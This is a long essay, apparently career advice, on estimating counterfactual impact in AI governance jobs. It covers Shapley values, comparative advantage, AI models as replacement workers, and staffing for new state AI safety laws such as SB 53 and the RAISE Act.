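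Several independent opinions are much better than one. If luck accounts for half of the variation in each employer's judgment, it accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the average of four. Applying for four similar jobs therefore gives the economist useful information even if she wants only one of them. 80,000 Hours generally recommends applying for jobs you don't expect to get, partly because many people underestimate themselves. The exception is when applying would take a noticeable fraction of the time you'd expect to spend in the job.

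She can also test herself without applying anywhere. She could pick a question that a current GovAI fellow has already written about, spend a weekend writing her own two-page answer before reading the fellow's, and ask an official which of the two is more useful without saying who wrote which. Doing this three times, with a different official each time, would take her less than a month of evenings. If an employer offers a paid trial of a week or two, that is better still, because it also covers what short tests leave out, such as how much supervision she needs.

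### Following fit or following importance

Brewer describes two views on how much personal fit should count when another kind of work seems more important. On the first, you narrow the options to problems that look good from an impartial point of view, then follow your excitement, your skills and any unusual opportunities. On the second, you keep asking which option has the highest expected value and take it even if the work is less interesting.

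Three arguments support choosing work that suits you. Thoughtful people who share the same aims have disagreed for years about which problems matter most, so your ranking may well be wrong. Predictions about the future are unreliable, but you probably know what you enjoy and are good at. And people seldom become excellent at something they don't care about. Brewer suggests that if one problem is up to ten times as important as another, the difference between being outstanding and being ordinary could easily outweigh that gap in importance.

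The evidence on performance partly supports that last argument, but only in certain jobs. In work like scientific research, 80,000 Hours thinks that moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could multiply a person's expected output several times. In a job where the top tenth of workers produce a quarter of the output, better fit can't make up for a tenfold difference in importance.

However, Brewer notes that people may care less about the subject of their work than about features common to many jobs, such as quick feedback or a close team. The economist might enjoy auditing AI models as much as studying accident rules if her colleagues were equally good. Hard work may also be enough to reach roughly the top 5% in a skill, and two skills at that level can already be a rare combination. If so, she gives up less than she fears by choosing the more important problem.

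Brewer's main objection to following excitement is that it would be surprising if the most useful job were also the most enjoyable. People's preferences also reflect prestige, location and their friends' opinions, and nothing makes these match what the world needs. When the job someone prefers also seems the most useful, a simpler explanation is motivated reasoning, or finding arguments for what we already want.

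The coincidence is a reason to check the conclusion, though it may still be right, since enjoyment does improve work. The economist could write down what she would need to learn about each job to prefer the one she likes less, and then try to find out whether it's true. If she can't think of anything, her estimates probably have little influence on her choice. Brewer ends undecided, sometimes thinking that the first view is clearly false and sometimes that people do better work when nobody, including themselves, is forcing them.

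### When the alternative worker is an AI model

So far the next-best candidate has been a person. Increasingly it might be an AI model, especially in technical research.

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, and did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how much of it AI had taken over. The figures therefore depend on Claude's assessment of its own role,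 but such a large rise in six months is hard to attribute to grading alone.

A model can do most of a task and still do it worse than an expert would. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured research skill more directly by giving models and human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each participant designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one advanced AI chip. The study recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

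The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert, with a plausible range from 1.15 to 4.4. It cost an average of $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' efficiency on this test has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, about every 15 months.

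People were still better at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment. The test also gave everyone a clear score to aim for, which researchers seldom have in real work. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested dropped by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the drop's size.

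Neither the 540 classified model submissions nor the experts' submissions contained a really new idea, so this is no evidence that the experts were more original. The test did not include choosing which problem to work on.

In a test closer to an ordinary job, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the two leading models averaged 65% on Epoch's marking scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models tested in November, including newer versions of those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the main findings.

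These results are consistent with what the frontier companies describe. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue, but AI may come to do that work too. In an experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched human researchers' judgment about the next step at difficult points in real projects 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

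Outside checks are harder to make. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, most of which Anthropic removed from the published version. METR estimated that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up.

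#### How the calculation changes

If GovAI would otherwise give the economist's work to an AI model, n is the value of what the model would produce. Using the model for this work wouldn't take it away from other work, so nothing corresponds to m. But GovAI would also save most of her salary, so she has to subtract the value of whatever it would spend the money on. If the model would produce work worth 7 and the savings would pay for other work worth 2, a fellow who achieves 10 adds 1, before subtracting the value of her own next option.

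In practice she would probably use AI models too, which raises v. Suppose each paper takes her eight weeks to gather and analyse data and two to choose the question and talk to officials, so she writes five in a 50-week year. If a model cuts the eight weeks to one, each paper takes three weeks and she can write about 17 a year. If her choice of questions makes each paper worth 2 more than the runner-up's, her advantage rises from 10 a year to about 33.

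By contrast, a fast analyst who could do the eight weeks of analysis in four used to finish eight papers a year while others finished five. That lead disappears once a model does the analysis in one week for everybody. Automation therefore makes a skill less valuable if models can replace it and more valuable if the rest of the work has to wait for it. The gain has a limit, because officials won't read 17 papers a year from one person, and getting them to act on the papers then becomes the scarce skill.

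The same comparison can favour starting early. Suppose the economist would achieve 6 units more than an AI model this year, 4 more next year, 2 more the year after and nothing extra after that. If she starts now, she adds 12 units in total. If she first takes a two-year degree, she adds only 2, unless the degree teaches her something that models will be slow to learn. Since nobody knows how fast her lead will shrink, she might prefer to study part-time or learn on the job.

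Some early work may also affect what AI models do later. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent*, an online post, accepts that research AI could soon do is less valuable today, including much AI safety research. But it gives several reasons to do some of it now. People need practice to recognise good safety work when a model produces it, and their examples can help train the models that will take over. They may also discover that the problem is harder than expected, in time to argue against using certain systems at all. And if each generation of models helps to build the next, an early mistake could carry through to all of them.

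The post's example of work that would be hard to hand over to AI is persuading rival companies not to race each other. A model might draft the agreement, but the companies still have to trust the people who bring it to them, and that trust can take years to build. (Even among people, the ablest person isn't always the right one to send, because a team also has to consider comparative advantage, meaning what each member would otherwise be doing.)

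## When colleagues want the same outcome

So far the economist has treated other people's choices as something to predict. But many of the people around her want the same outcome and are predicting her choices too. Even if all their estimates are correct, they can do less good by deciding separately than they could together.

Say she and an engineer are both pressing officials to adopt a reporting rule worth 100 units. If the officials will act only after hearing from both of them, they won't adopt the rule without her, so her counterfactual impact is 100. The same is true of the engineer, so their impacts add up to 200, twice what the rule is worth.

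Now suppose that either of them could have persuaded the officials alone. If she had stayed at home, the engineer would still have succeeded, so her impact is 0. The engineer's impact is 0 for the same reason. Their impacts add up to 0, although together they produced 100.

Donors who rely on sums like these can waste money. 80,000 Hours' *Doing good together* gives a hypothetical example in which GiveWell researches charities and The Life You Can Save, which promotes giving, publicises the research. Each spends $6, and together they raise $10 in donations that neither could have raised alone. Each can truthfully tell donors that it turned $6 into $10, but a donor who funds both has spent $12 to raise $10.

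This mistake is called double counting. The donor can avoid it by comparing the two organisations' joint result with their joint cost. But that comparison is wrong if GiveWell has already done the research or would have done it anyway, because that money is spent either way. In that case, the publicity is worth up to $10.

80,000 Hours doubts that double counting is common, because many organisations claim only part of a result. When it helps someone change career, for example, it typically assumes that it only brought the change forward by one to three years. Organisations can also undercount their impact. If each of two organisations would have done the publicity had the other not, neither can claim any credit, and both may decide not to do it.

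### The Shapley value

Game theorists have a way of dividing a joint result so that the shares always add up. It is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley. Imagine people joining a project one at a time, and note how much the total rises when a particular person joins. That person's Shapley value is the average rise over every possible order of joining. For the economist and the engineer there are only two orders:

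| Order of joining | Economist adds, if both are needed | Economist adds, if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Economist, then engineer | 0 | 100 |
| Engineer, then economist | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 50 | 50 |

The engineer also gets 50 in both cases, so the total is 100 each time.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that Shapley values measure impact better than counterfactuals do. They divide credit into shares that add up to the total. People who contribute equally get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and nobody can get more credit by waiting to join last. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each get half the credit for calculus, whereas a counterfactual measure gives neither any credit because the other invented it too.

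The argument is especially appealing when people do harm together. Sempere imagines ten people who each copy GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and release it to the public. The first release does all the damage, which he puts at 10 million units. Each person can say that the other nine would have done it anyway, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0. Each person's Shapley value, however, is −1 million.

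His most important claim is about choices. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and produces 15 units, or each can fund a separate project that costs $1,000 and produces 10. The totals are:

| | Bob funds the joint project | Bob funds his own |
|---|---|---|
| Alice funds the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds her own | 10 | 20 |

If both fund the joint project, each has a counterfactual impact of 15, because the project would fail if either withdrew. If they fund separate projects, each has an impact of 10. Someone who maximizes counterfactual impact will therefore prefer the joint project, although it does less good in total. The Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so they rank the options correctly.

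### Counterfactuals and the right choice

Defenders of counterfactual impact reply that it gives the right answer when applied to the right choice. Alice is choosing between 15 and 10 only if she can't talk to Bob before either of them pays. If she can, her options are to leave things as they are, for a total of 15, or to persuade him to split up, for a total of 20. Persuading him has a counterfactual impact of 5, so she should do it.

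Individual impacts don't have to add up to the total, as with the law that needed ten supporters. To find what the economist and the engineer achieved as a pair, you have to compare what happened with what would have happened without either of them. The difference is 100 in both versions of the story.

Dividing the credit can also lead to bad choices. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* retells a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A hundred people will die unless you and three others all join a rescue. You could instead save fifty people elsewhere by yourself. Your share of the joint rescue is only twenty-five lives, so if you compare shares you will leave, and fifty more people will die than if you had stayed.

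In a companion case, four rescuers are enough to save the hundred, and you can either join them as a fifth or save ten other people alone. If you join, you let the ten die without saving anyone extra, because the other four would have managed without you. Joining only looks better if you credit yourself with an equal share of the rescue, which is 20 lives.

The same thing can happen in hiring. Sempere considers a post worth 100 units with three equally good applicants who have nothing else to do. The Shapley value is 75 for the organisation and about 8.3 for each applicant, including the two it turns down. A fourth applicant would add nothing but would have a Shapley value of 5. If she chose by Shapley value, she would apply even if she could do something worth 3 elsewhere, and the world would lose that 3.

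*What We Together Do*, a rough draft by Parfit (1988), discusses a choice with the same structure as Alice and Bob's. If both fund the joint project, each has done the best they could given what the other did, yet together they have done worse than they might have. Parfit had once thought that such cases called for an extra moral principle about what groups do. In the draft he argues instead that only individuals make decisions, so each person should predict what the others will do and then choose whatever has the best expected result. If Alice and Bob know that they share an aim and face the same options, each can expect the other to go for the 20.

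Colleagues who want the same outcome can predict each other's choices when one option stands out. If two options are equally good and both people must choose the same one, neither has any basis for a prediction. Parfit describes a case where two people who can't communicate should settle for saving nine lives. There are two ways to save ten, but each works only if both people choose it. Saving nine stands out because there is only one way to do it.

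People who work in the same small field can usually ask each other. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, a post that argues for Shapley values, describes three teams that could each try to develop a vaccine, each with an independent 50% chance of success. A commenter assigned a value of 8 to a vaccine and a cost of 2 to each attempt.

| Teams that try | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value after costs |
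|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

A team that assumes the other two will try has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. That chance is worth 1 unit, less than the attempt costs. If all three teams reason this way, they all drop out and nobody gets a vaccine. If they decide by their Shapley values, all three go ahead, because each value is positive at a third of a unit, and the total net value is 1. If they talk, they can agree that only one or two will try, which raises the total to 2.

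So the economist should choose by comparing what would happen under each option, including how other people would react. The Shapley value is suited instead to dividing credit for something people have already done together, such as splitting a prize or the proceeds of a joint project.

Even there it has a weakness, because the shares depend on who counts as one participant. In another of Sempere's examples, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity's reminders raise this to 35%. If the state government counts as one participant, the charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's share falls to about 45,000, although nobody has acted differently. 80,000 Hours lists other ways to divide credit but ends up relying on judgment. Dividing credit by cost, for example, rewards waste, and dividing it by bargaining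 power favours whoever already has money.

### Leverage and displacement

Working on a project can draw other people's money or time into it (leverage) or push them out of it (displacement). Accounting for these reactions often means asking where that money or time would otherwise have gone.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) illustrates leverage with a charity that spends $5,000 on pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 distributing them. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. Dividing everyone's spending by all the lives saved gives $10 per life, while dividing the charity's spending by the 750 extra lives gives about $6.67. GiveWell used the first method in 2011 and later switched to the second, which it thinks better reflects what the charity changes. The charity's impact depends on what the government would otherwise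 have done. If the government would have saved 900 lives with its $5,000, the charity's spending would have saved only 100 more.

Displacement is the reverse. GiveWell's *The fungibility question* (2024) estimates the chance that another large funder would pay for a malaria prevention programme if GiveWell didn't. The estimate is 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell also estimates that money from the Global Fund, one of those funders, would do about 14% as much good in its next use. The formula for a job applies here too, with v and n both equal to 1 and m equal to 0.14:

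value of a dollar in Sokoto = 1 − 0.20 + (0.20 × 0.14) = 0.83

value of a dollar in Togo = 1 − 0.65 + (0.65 × 0.14) = 0.44

A reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, and a GiveWell staff member replied that they were necessarily subjective guesses. GiveWell has occasionally checked such guesses by looking at what happened to programmes it had declined to fund. The economist could similarly look at what happened to projects her colleagues considered and dropped.

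In careers, the resource is mostly people's time. Suppose the economist persuades an engineer to help with her training course, where the engineer adds 6 units of value. If the engineer leaves a bank to do this, the economist can count nearly all 6 as a gain. If the engineer leaves another safety organisation, where they were adding 5, the gain is 1. When everyone shares an aim, leverage gains less because the people recruited were already doing useful work, and displacement does less harm because the people displaced will probably find other useful work.

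### When the better researcher should run the office

Colleagues with a shared aim also have to decide who does what. Asha and Ben have both applied to a small institute that needs one researcher and one person in operations, which covers hiring, budgets and the office. They would achieve:

| | Research | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Asha | 10 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 3 |

Asha and Ben achieve more in total if Asha does operations and Ben does research. The total is then 9 + 8 = 17. If they swapped jobs, it would be 10 + 3 = 13, because Asha would contribute 1 more but Ben would contribute 5 less. Asha's comparative advantage is therefore in operations, even though she is better than Ben at both jobs and better at research than at operations.

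The result holds only if the institute needs one person in each job. If it could use two researchers equally well and manage without anyone in operations, both should do research, for a total of 18. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* makes the same point. Comparative advantage matters when a second person in the same job adds much less than the first, or when each job is worth little without the other.

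Asha and Ben need to know how well each would do in both jobs, and they need to value the work in roughly the same way. Some of these numbers will be guesses, especially Ben's 3 if he has never worked in operations. The swap is still better unless the true figure is above 7, so they could probably decide after he spends a month running the institute's next hiring round.

Each also needs to know what the other will do. If Ben has committed to operations and won't move, Asha should do research. If she takes operations because she expects Ben to do the research, and he then accepts a job elsewhere, the institute has no researcher and she achieves 9. She would have achieved 10 by staying in research.

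In the early days of 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd and a colleague called Matt were each deciding whether to run the charity or earn money to fund it. They judged that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, although earning money might have been the better choice for him if they had ignored Matt's options.

The online post *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* argues that such cases are uncommon and that the idea of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps. 80,000 Hours agrees that the idea is hard to apply. It advises people to start with the job where they would do the most good on their own, and to adjust only as far as they have evidence about everyone else. It also warns them against comparing themselves with friends. If the economist's friends all write better than she does, she may conclude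 that writing is not her strength, even if few other people in AI governance write as well as she does.

### What remains of the three ways to make a difference

Shared aims remove most of the gain from doing a job differently, and the gain that remains comes from differences in knowledge and ideas. If the next-best candidate at the regulator wants what the economist wants and knows what she knows, the two will set nearly the same deadlines, and v − n will be close to 0.

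People who want the same outcome can still differ greatly in how well they do the work, so an especially able person can still make a difference. Part of that difference may appear in other people's work. A commenter under *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* recalls a legal question that would have taken their team hours or even days to answer, but that someone with the right background answered in about ten minutes. The civil servant who wrote the post replied that saving colleagues time counts only if another hire would have saved them less.

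A person makes the most difference by doing neglected work. But 80,000 Hours points out that in a community with shared values, somebody will fill the most valuable jobs, so looking for a job nobody else would take can lead people away from useful work. The work left undone is often work that everyone wants done but expects someone else to do. Donors, too, wait to see whether others will fund a charity, and meanwhile its managers spend their time raising money.

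Acting independently doesn't solve this. If five people could each run the economist's course for regulators, and each decides alone with a 40% chance of going ahead, there is an 8% chance that nobody runs it and a 66% chance that at least two do. A shared list where people put their names next to the work they plan to do would prevent most of these gaps and duplication. 80,000 Hours recommends treating the whole group's work as a portfolio by listing the best opportunities, working out who would ideally take each one, and then doing whatever moves the group closest to that allocation.

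Colleagues may also have left something undone because they think it would do harm. If five people each have a 20% chance of judging a harmful project worthwhile, and each is free to start it, there is a 67% chance that at least one will. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, as 80,000 Hours describes it, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep the discovery secret, but one mentions it at a conference.

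For risky work, 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view of the group. So before the economist takes on something that several capable colleagues have passed over, she should ask them whether they were too busy or thought it was a bad idea. If the worst outcome is a few wasted months, she can reasonably go ahead even if most of them are unconvinced.

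## Careers in AI governance

Following the median view of colleagues makes sense at an institute where everyone wants the same outcome, but less sense in a legislature, where colleagues may want opposite outcomes. AI governance includes both kinds of workplace, so the economist has to estimate different things for different jobs.

| Job | What usually makes the difference | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
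| Legislative staff | Aims or priorities that the next-best candidate doesn't share | How the other finalists would advise on a current bill |
| Civil servants and regulators | Technical, legal and institutional knowledge that few people combine | How long the last such post stayed empty, and who finally took it |
| Policy researchers | Clearer or more usable work than the next-best researcher's | A draft rule that an official changed after reading an earlier paper |
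| Advocates | Meetings that would not otherwise take place | Officials who have not yet heard the argument from anyone |
| Standards and audit specialists | Rare skills, often applied to tests that nobody has built yet | Legal duties that no existing test can check |

Plenty of jobs will break this pattern. A regulator who writes rules, for example, may make most of her difference through her priorities.

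### Researchers and advocates

In 2025 an advocate in Washington tried to count everyone working on AI governance in the United States. The total was equivalent to 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The advocate searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn and sorted people by job title, counting "fellow" or "policy analyst" as research and "government relations" or "communications" as advocacy. Managers and support staff were counted under whichever kind of work their organisation did.

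The count leaves out government employees, most professors, technical safety researchers, and people who recruit or raise money for the field. It also leaves out British institutes, although GovAI alone had 32 research posts and much of its work is relevant to American policy. The advocate made quick judgments about who belonged and didn't publish the list of names. Still, the two groups would be equal only if the count had missed almost 150 advocates.

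Researchers who do some advocacy don't close the gap either. If 200 researchers each spent a tenth of their time on it, and were half as effective as professionals, they would do the work of ten more full-time advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates would still be almost three to one.

One advocate concluded that many AI governance researchers should switch to advocacy, because policy research does good mainly by helping someone persuade a decision-maker. Full-time researchers are worth employing when there are many advocates, since better research helps all of them, but in a very small group everyone should advocate. If the returns to each kind of work grow logarithmically with the number of people doing it, and research and advocacy have the same potential, the next advocate would add about 3.6 times as much as the next researcher.

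But the comparison counts only advocates as users of research, when officials and legislative staff use it too. An official could find the economist's paper and change a rule without an advocate's help.

The count also shows only that advocates are few, not that advocacy jobs are hard to fill. The advocate left out ten colleagues at their own organisation because most of the big donors in AI safety had refused to fund it, and all ten would probably soon need other work. The ten were equal to almost a fifth of all the advocates counted in American AI governance. Anyone hiring an advocate then could have chosen from ten experienced people. The shortage was of money, so a newcomer who could raise some from outside the field would have added more than one who only applied for a vacancy.

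These figures also predate the state laws that now regulate the most advanced AI models, so they have probably changed. The economist can get better evidence about her own work by asking herself which officials she has spoken to in the past month and whether any of them said they would do something differently. If she can't name one, her research may be reaching only other researchers.

### Private work with officials

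A co-founder of the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) thinks the field also neglects work that outsiders can't see. About 70% of CeSIA's work is private memos and letters, each for a single policymaker. The co-founder guesses that about 90% of policy work inside governments is also hidden from outsiders. Newcomers see open letters, podcasts and research papers, so they may imitate those and overlook the rest.

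The CeSIA co-founder used to bring urgent talking points to meetings with officials, a method they call the bazooka. They now prefer to ask what an official is working on that month and send a short note about it, even if CeSIA is more concerned with other subjects. Weeks later, the official may call with a question about one of them. CeSIA helped in this way with the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme under which AI developers report how they manage risks. CeSIA got questions added about whistleblower protection and about when a severe risk becomes unreasonable.

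The best way to approach policymakers depends on how many people hold power. In France, the co-founder says, three or four people in the executive may matter for AI policy, and they all know each other, so one bad meeting can do lasting damage. The British Parliament has hundreds of members, so the campaign group ControlAI, which has briefed more than 140 of them, could continue its work even if some of those meetings went badly.

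Work done in private looks neglected however many people do it, so it is hard to tell whether it actually is neglected. An economist can't count memos she never sees, but she can ask an official how many groups have written to them about accident reporting in the past three months.

The effects of private policy advice are hard to check. Someone who works on AI policy in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the results for which it claimed partial credit, and CeSIA's co-founder clarified that it had been absent from the vast majority of the discussions behind the big decisions listed. The critic added that outsiders can't criticise private advice, so bad advice may go uncorrected. Advisers who want to stay welcome may avoid awkward subjects, and they can lose their access at the next election.

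An economist who advises an official can partly guard against overestimating her influence by writing down, before each meeting, what she expects the official to do without her advice. If she predicts a 30-day reporting deadline and the official chooses 30 days, she should claim little credit, even if the official thanks her warmly.

### When the other candidate wants the opposite

Donald Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI within a day or two of taking office and ordered a new plan. Dean Ball, who drafted the plan, describes this in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*. In party politics, the next-best candidate may fail to match your work and may also undo it.

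Suppose a legislator who supports a bill on accident reporting would have an impact of 10, and an opponent who would block it would have an impact of −10. Electing the supporter instead of the opponent makes a difference of 20, twice the supporter's direct impact. The number of seats is fixed, so the loser can't block the bill from another seat.

The choice between two finalists at an institute like GovAI usually matters much less, because both probably worry about the same risks.

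A job on a legislator's staff is somewhere in between. Legislators hire people who suit them, so the finalists probably support the same party, but party is a poor guide to people's views on AI. Ball told 80,000 Hours that the Republican coalition includes both technology optimists and populists who distrust the industry, and that the movement to pause AI might fit most naturally on the right. Two finalists for the same job in a Republican office could therefore give opposite advice on the same bill.

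The legislator still makes the decision, and an adviser's opinion may settle only one vote in four. In that case, the economist achieves 2.5 and an adviser with opposed views would achieve −2.5, so the difference is 5. The rejected candidate may give the same advice in another office. If they do as much harm there, m is −2.5 and the economist's impact falls to 2.5.

She should also find out what the legislator wants an adviser for. Her priorities will matter a great deal if the job is to decide which bills are worth supporting, but little if it is mostly writing standard clauses. An AI model may soon do that drafting. Ball says that young government staff already use AI models to help draft laws.

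### How much officials can decide

Officials can have a lot of discretion even when they have no formal power. Dean Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in mid-April 2025, according to MeriTalk, and left on 11 August. The office had 25 or 30 staff, controlled no budget and couldn't give orders to other agencies. But the president had asked it to write the AI Action Plan, and Ball spent much of his first two weeks writing a draft. He recalls in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that this draft was not very different from the final version, which made more than 90 recommendations.

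He then spent two and a half months getting agencies to agree. When their comments conflicted, he chose between them, because he "held the pen". He also designed the approval process so that, until the last minute, each agency saw only the parts that concerned it. This reduced the risk of leaks and of objections from people with no stake in the matter.

Some of the plan's contents depended on Ball's judgment too. It put less emphasis than the Biden administration had on building data centres on federal land, partly because he didn't think a shortage of land was holding construction back. He wanted a section on farming but left it out because he hadn't found a proposal he felt sure about. Another writer could easily have made different choices.

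Ball had much less freedom over the plan's aims. The president wanted American dominance in AI, and the White House personnel office screened applicants for loyalty, even asking them to predict the president's position on issues they had never discussed with him. Anyone else who passed that screening would probably have written a plan with the same aims, so most of the difference Ball made was in the details.

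People will disagree about whether that difference was good. Ball is sceptical of most proposals to regulate AI, so someone who wants strict rules might have preferred another author. But he also takes some of the dangers seriously, and the next-best candidate might not have. Ball is the main source for this account of his influence, though he says he was far from the plan's only author.

Ball's experience also suggests what officials need from researchers. He had done most of his research before he joined, and by the end of his first month he had at most five minutes for a typical request. He concluded that the White House is a poor place to develop new ideas and that people should arrive with theirs already worked out. Of the roughly 10,000 public comments on the plan, he found a few extremely useful, such as specific suggestions about power for data centres. At GovAI, the economist might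 therefore influence more decisions by proposing a precise reporting deadline than by writing a long paper on why accidents matter.

Career civil servants have another kind of influence. Ball complains that he received policy recommendations with two hours to approve them and none of the background. If he couldn't check a recommendation in that time, whoever wrote it had largely made the decision.

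In *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider*, Wiblin and Harris (2023) interviewed Collins, who had spent a year in the same White House office under President Biden. He says little about how much he decided himself, but he explains why newcomers find it hard to decide anything. The organisation chart didn't show who had power, and some groups with dull names had a great deal. People kept their knowledge of how to get things done in their heads and passed it on over coffee. In work related to national security, a security clearance also helped, because papers for senior officials often included secret material.

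Most White House staff stay for only 12 to 24 months, so many leave soon after they have learned all this. Civil servants who stay for decades can be much harder to replace. The economist's years at the finance ministry may be more useful than she expects, although mainly within the same government.

Even two jobs on the same policy can require different people. Ball told Lawfare that carrying out the plan was "an entirely separate skillset" that he didn't have. He left partly because he thought the work needed people the agencies already knew and trusted.

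### Staffing the new state laws

New state laws have created work that calls for several kinds of knowledge at once. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish a safety framework, register with a new state office, report critical incidents to it within 72 hours, and file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Illinois's SB 315 will also require annual independent audits from 2028.

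An official who receives an incident report has to understand what went wrong with the model, judge whether the developer broke the law, and know how to get other parts of the government to act. New York gave this job to its financial regulator, and the law firm Alston & Bird points out that the regulator's authority now extends to large AI developers outside finance.

People in these jobs also have discretion. The new office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while private individuals can't sue under the act. The attorney general's staff will therefore strongly influence which violations are penalized.

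#### Whether agencies struggle to hire

New York announced the office's first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026. This was almost six months after the governor signed the final version of the law and just over three months before enforcement begins. Gilman is a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. In November the attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit, led by a lawyer already on staff, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

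The slow start may mean suitable candidates were scarce, but setting up a new office takes time anyway. The state did find experienced lawyers for both senior posts. It may have more trouble finding people who can examine a model, since they could instead work for the companies it regulates.

StateScoop also reports a November survey of state governments in which 75% of respondents named insufficient staffing as a major challenge. This is weaker evidence of a shortage of candidates than it looks, because the survey was about officials who direct state governments' own AI projects, not regulators of AI companies. Also, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget, so agencies may be understaffed because they can't fund posts, even if plenty of people want to work there.

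The economist could tell these problems apart by asking the New York office how many posts it has money for, how many it has filled, and how many good applicants it had for the last one. If it has ten funded posts and three employees, she may be hard to replace. If it has only three funded posts, all filled, she would help more by persuading the legislature to pay for a fourth.

#### Auditors and the tests they need

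The case for auditors is easier to make because the law will require audits that hardly anyone has experience doing yet. Besides the Illinois requirement, California's governor ordered officials in September to speed up a system for independent safety audits. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

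A researcher at Transluce, which builds tools for evaluating AI models, argues that good regulation needs better ways of measuring what the models do. American regulators could set fuel-efficiency standards for cars only because they had a machine that tested every car the same way. AI developers still largely choose how to measure their own systems, which makes the results hard to compare. METR often needs months of staff time to build and run a single set of tests. Companies are also reluctant to let auditors see their models and data, so someone has to develop secure ways of checking a model without copying it.

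The researcher says few people combine technical skill with an understanding of governance. Transluce has an interest in making this claim because it wants to recruit such people. But the legal deadlines are real, and a regulator can't enforce a standard if nobody knows how to test for compliance.

Someone who can build these tests may therefore make more difference now than in a few years. Once developers have to pay for audits, accounting and security firms will probably train their own specialists. If the economist started a year before they did, her contribution could be about a year's progress, plus any lasting improvement in how they do the work. A licensing system could delay those firms' entry, but it could also keep her out.

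### When nobody is hiring for the gap

A software developer with a first-class degree in philosophy noticed that AI researchers and policymakers often misunderstood each other, and decided to become a translator between them. The developer took a master's degree in Canada, wrote a thesis on how governments could prepare for AI crises, completed a government internship, and sent a senior official regular summaries of safety research. They then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to every organisation affiliated with the International AI Safety Report that had a vacancy, but didn't get any interviews.

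Researchers and officials had said the developer sounded highly qualified. Looking back, the developer thought Canada had few such jobs and that employers may have preferred someone with AI governance experience. The plan also depended on convincing researchers or officials that they were misunderstanding each other, since people who haven't noticed a misunderstanding won't hire anyone to correct it.

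This is one person's experience in one country, but it shows a weakness in the usual evidence of demand. In 2023 Collins described a shortage of people with technical AI expertise who wanted to do policy work. He meant that governments lacked such people, but governments may not have created jobs for them. He also recommended fellowships that place scientists in government, which help because ordinary vacancies often don't suit scientists.

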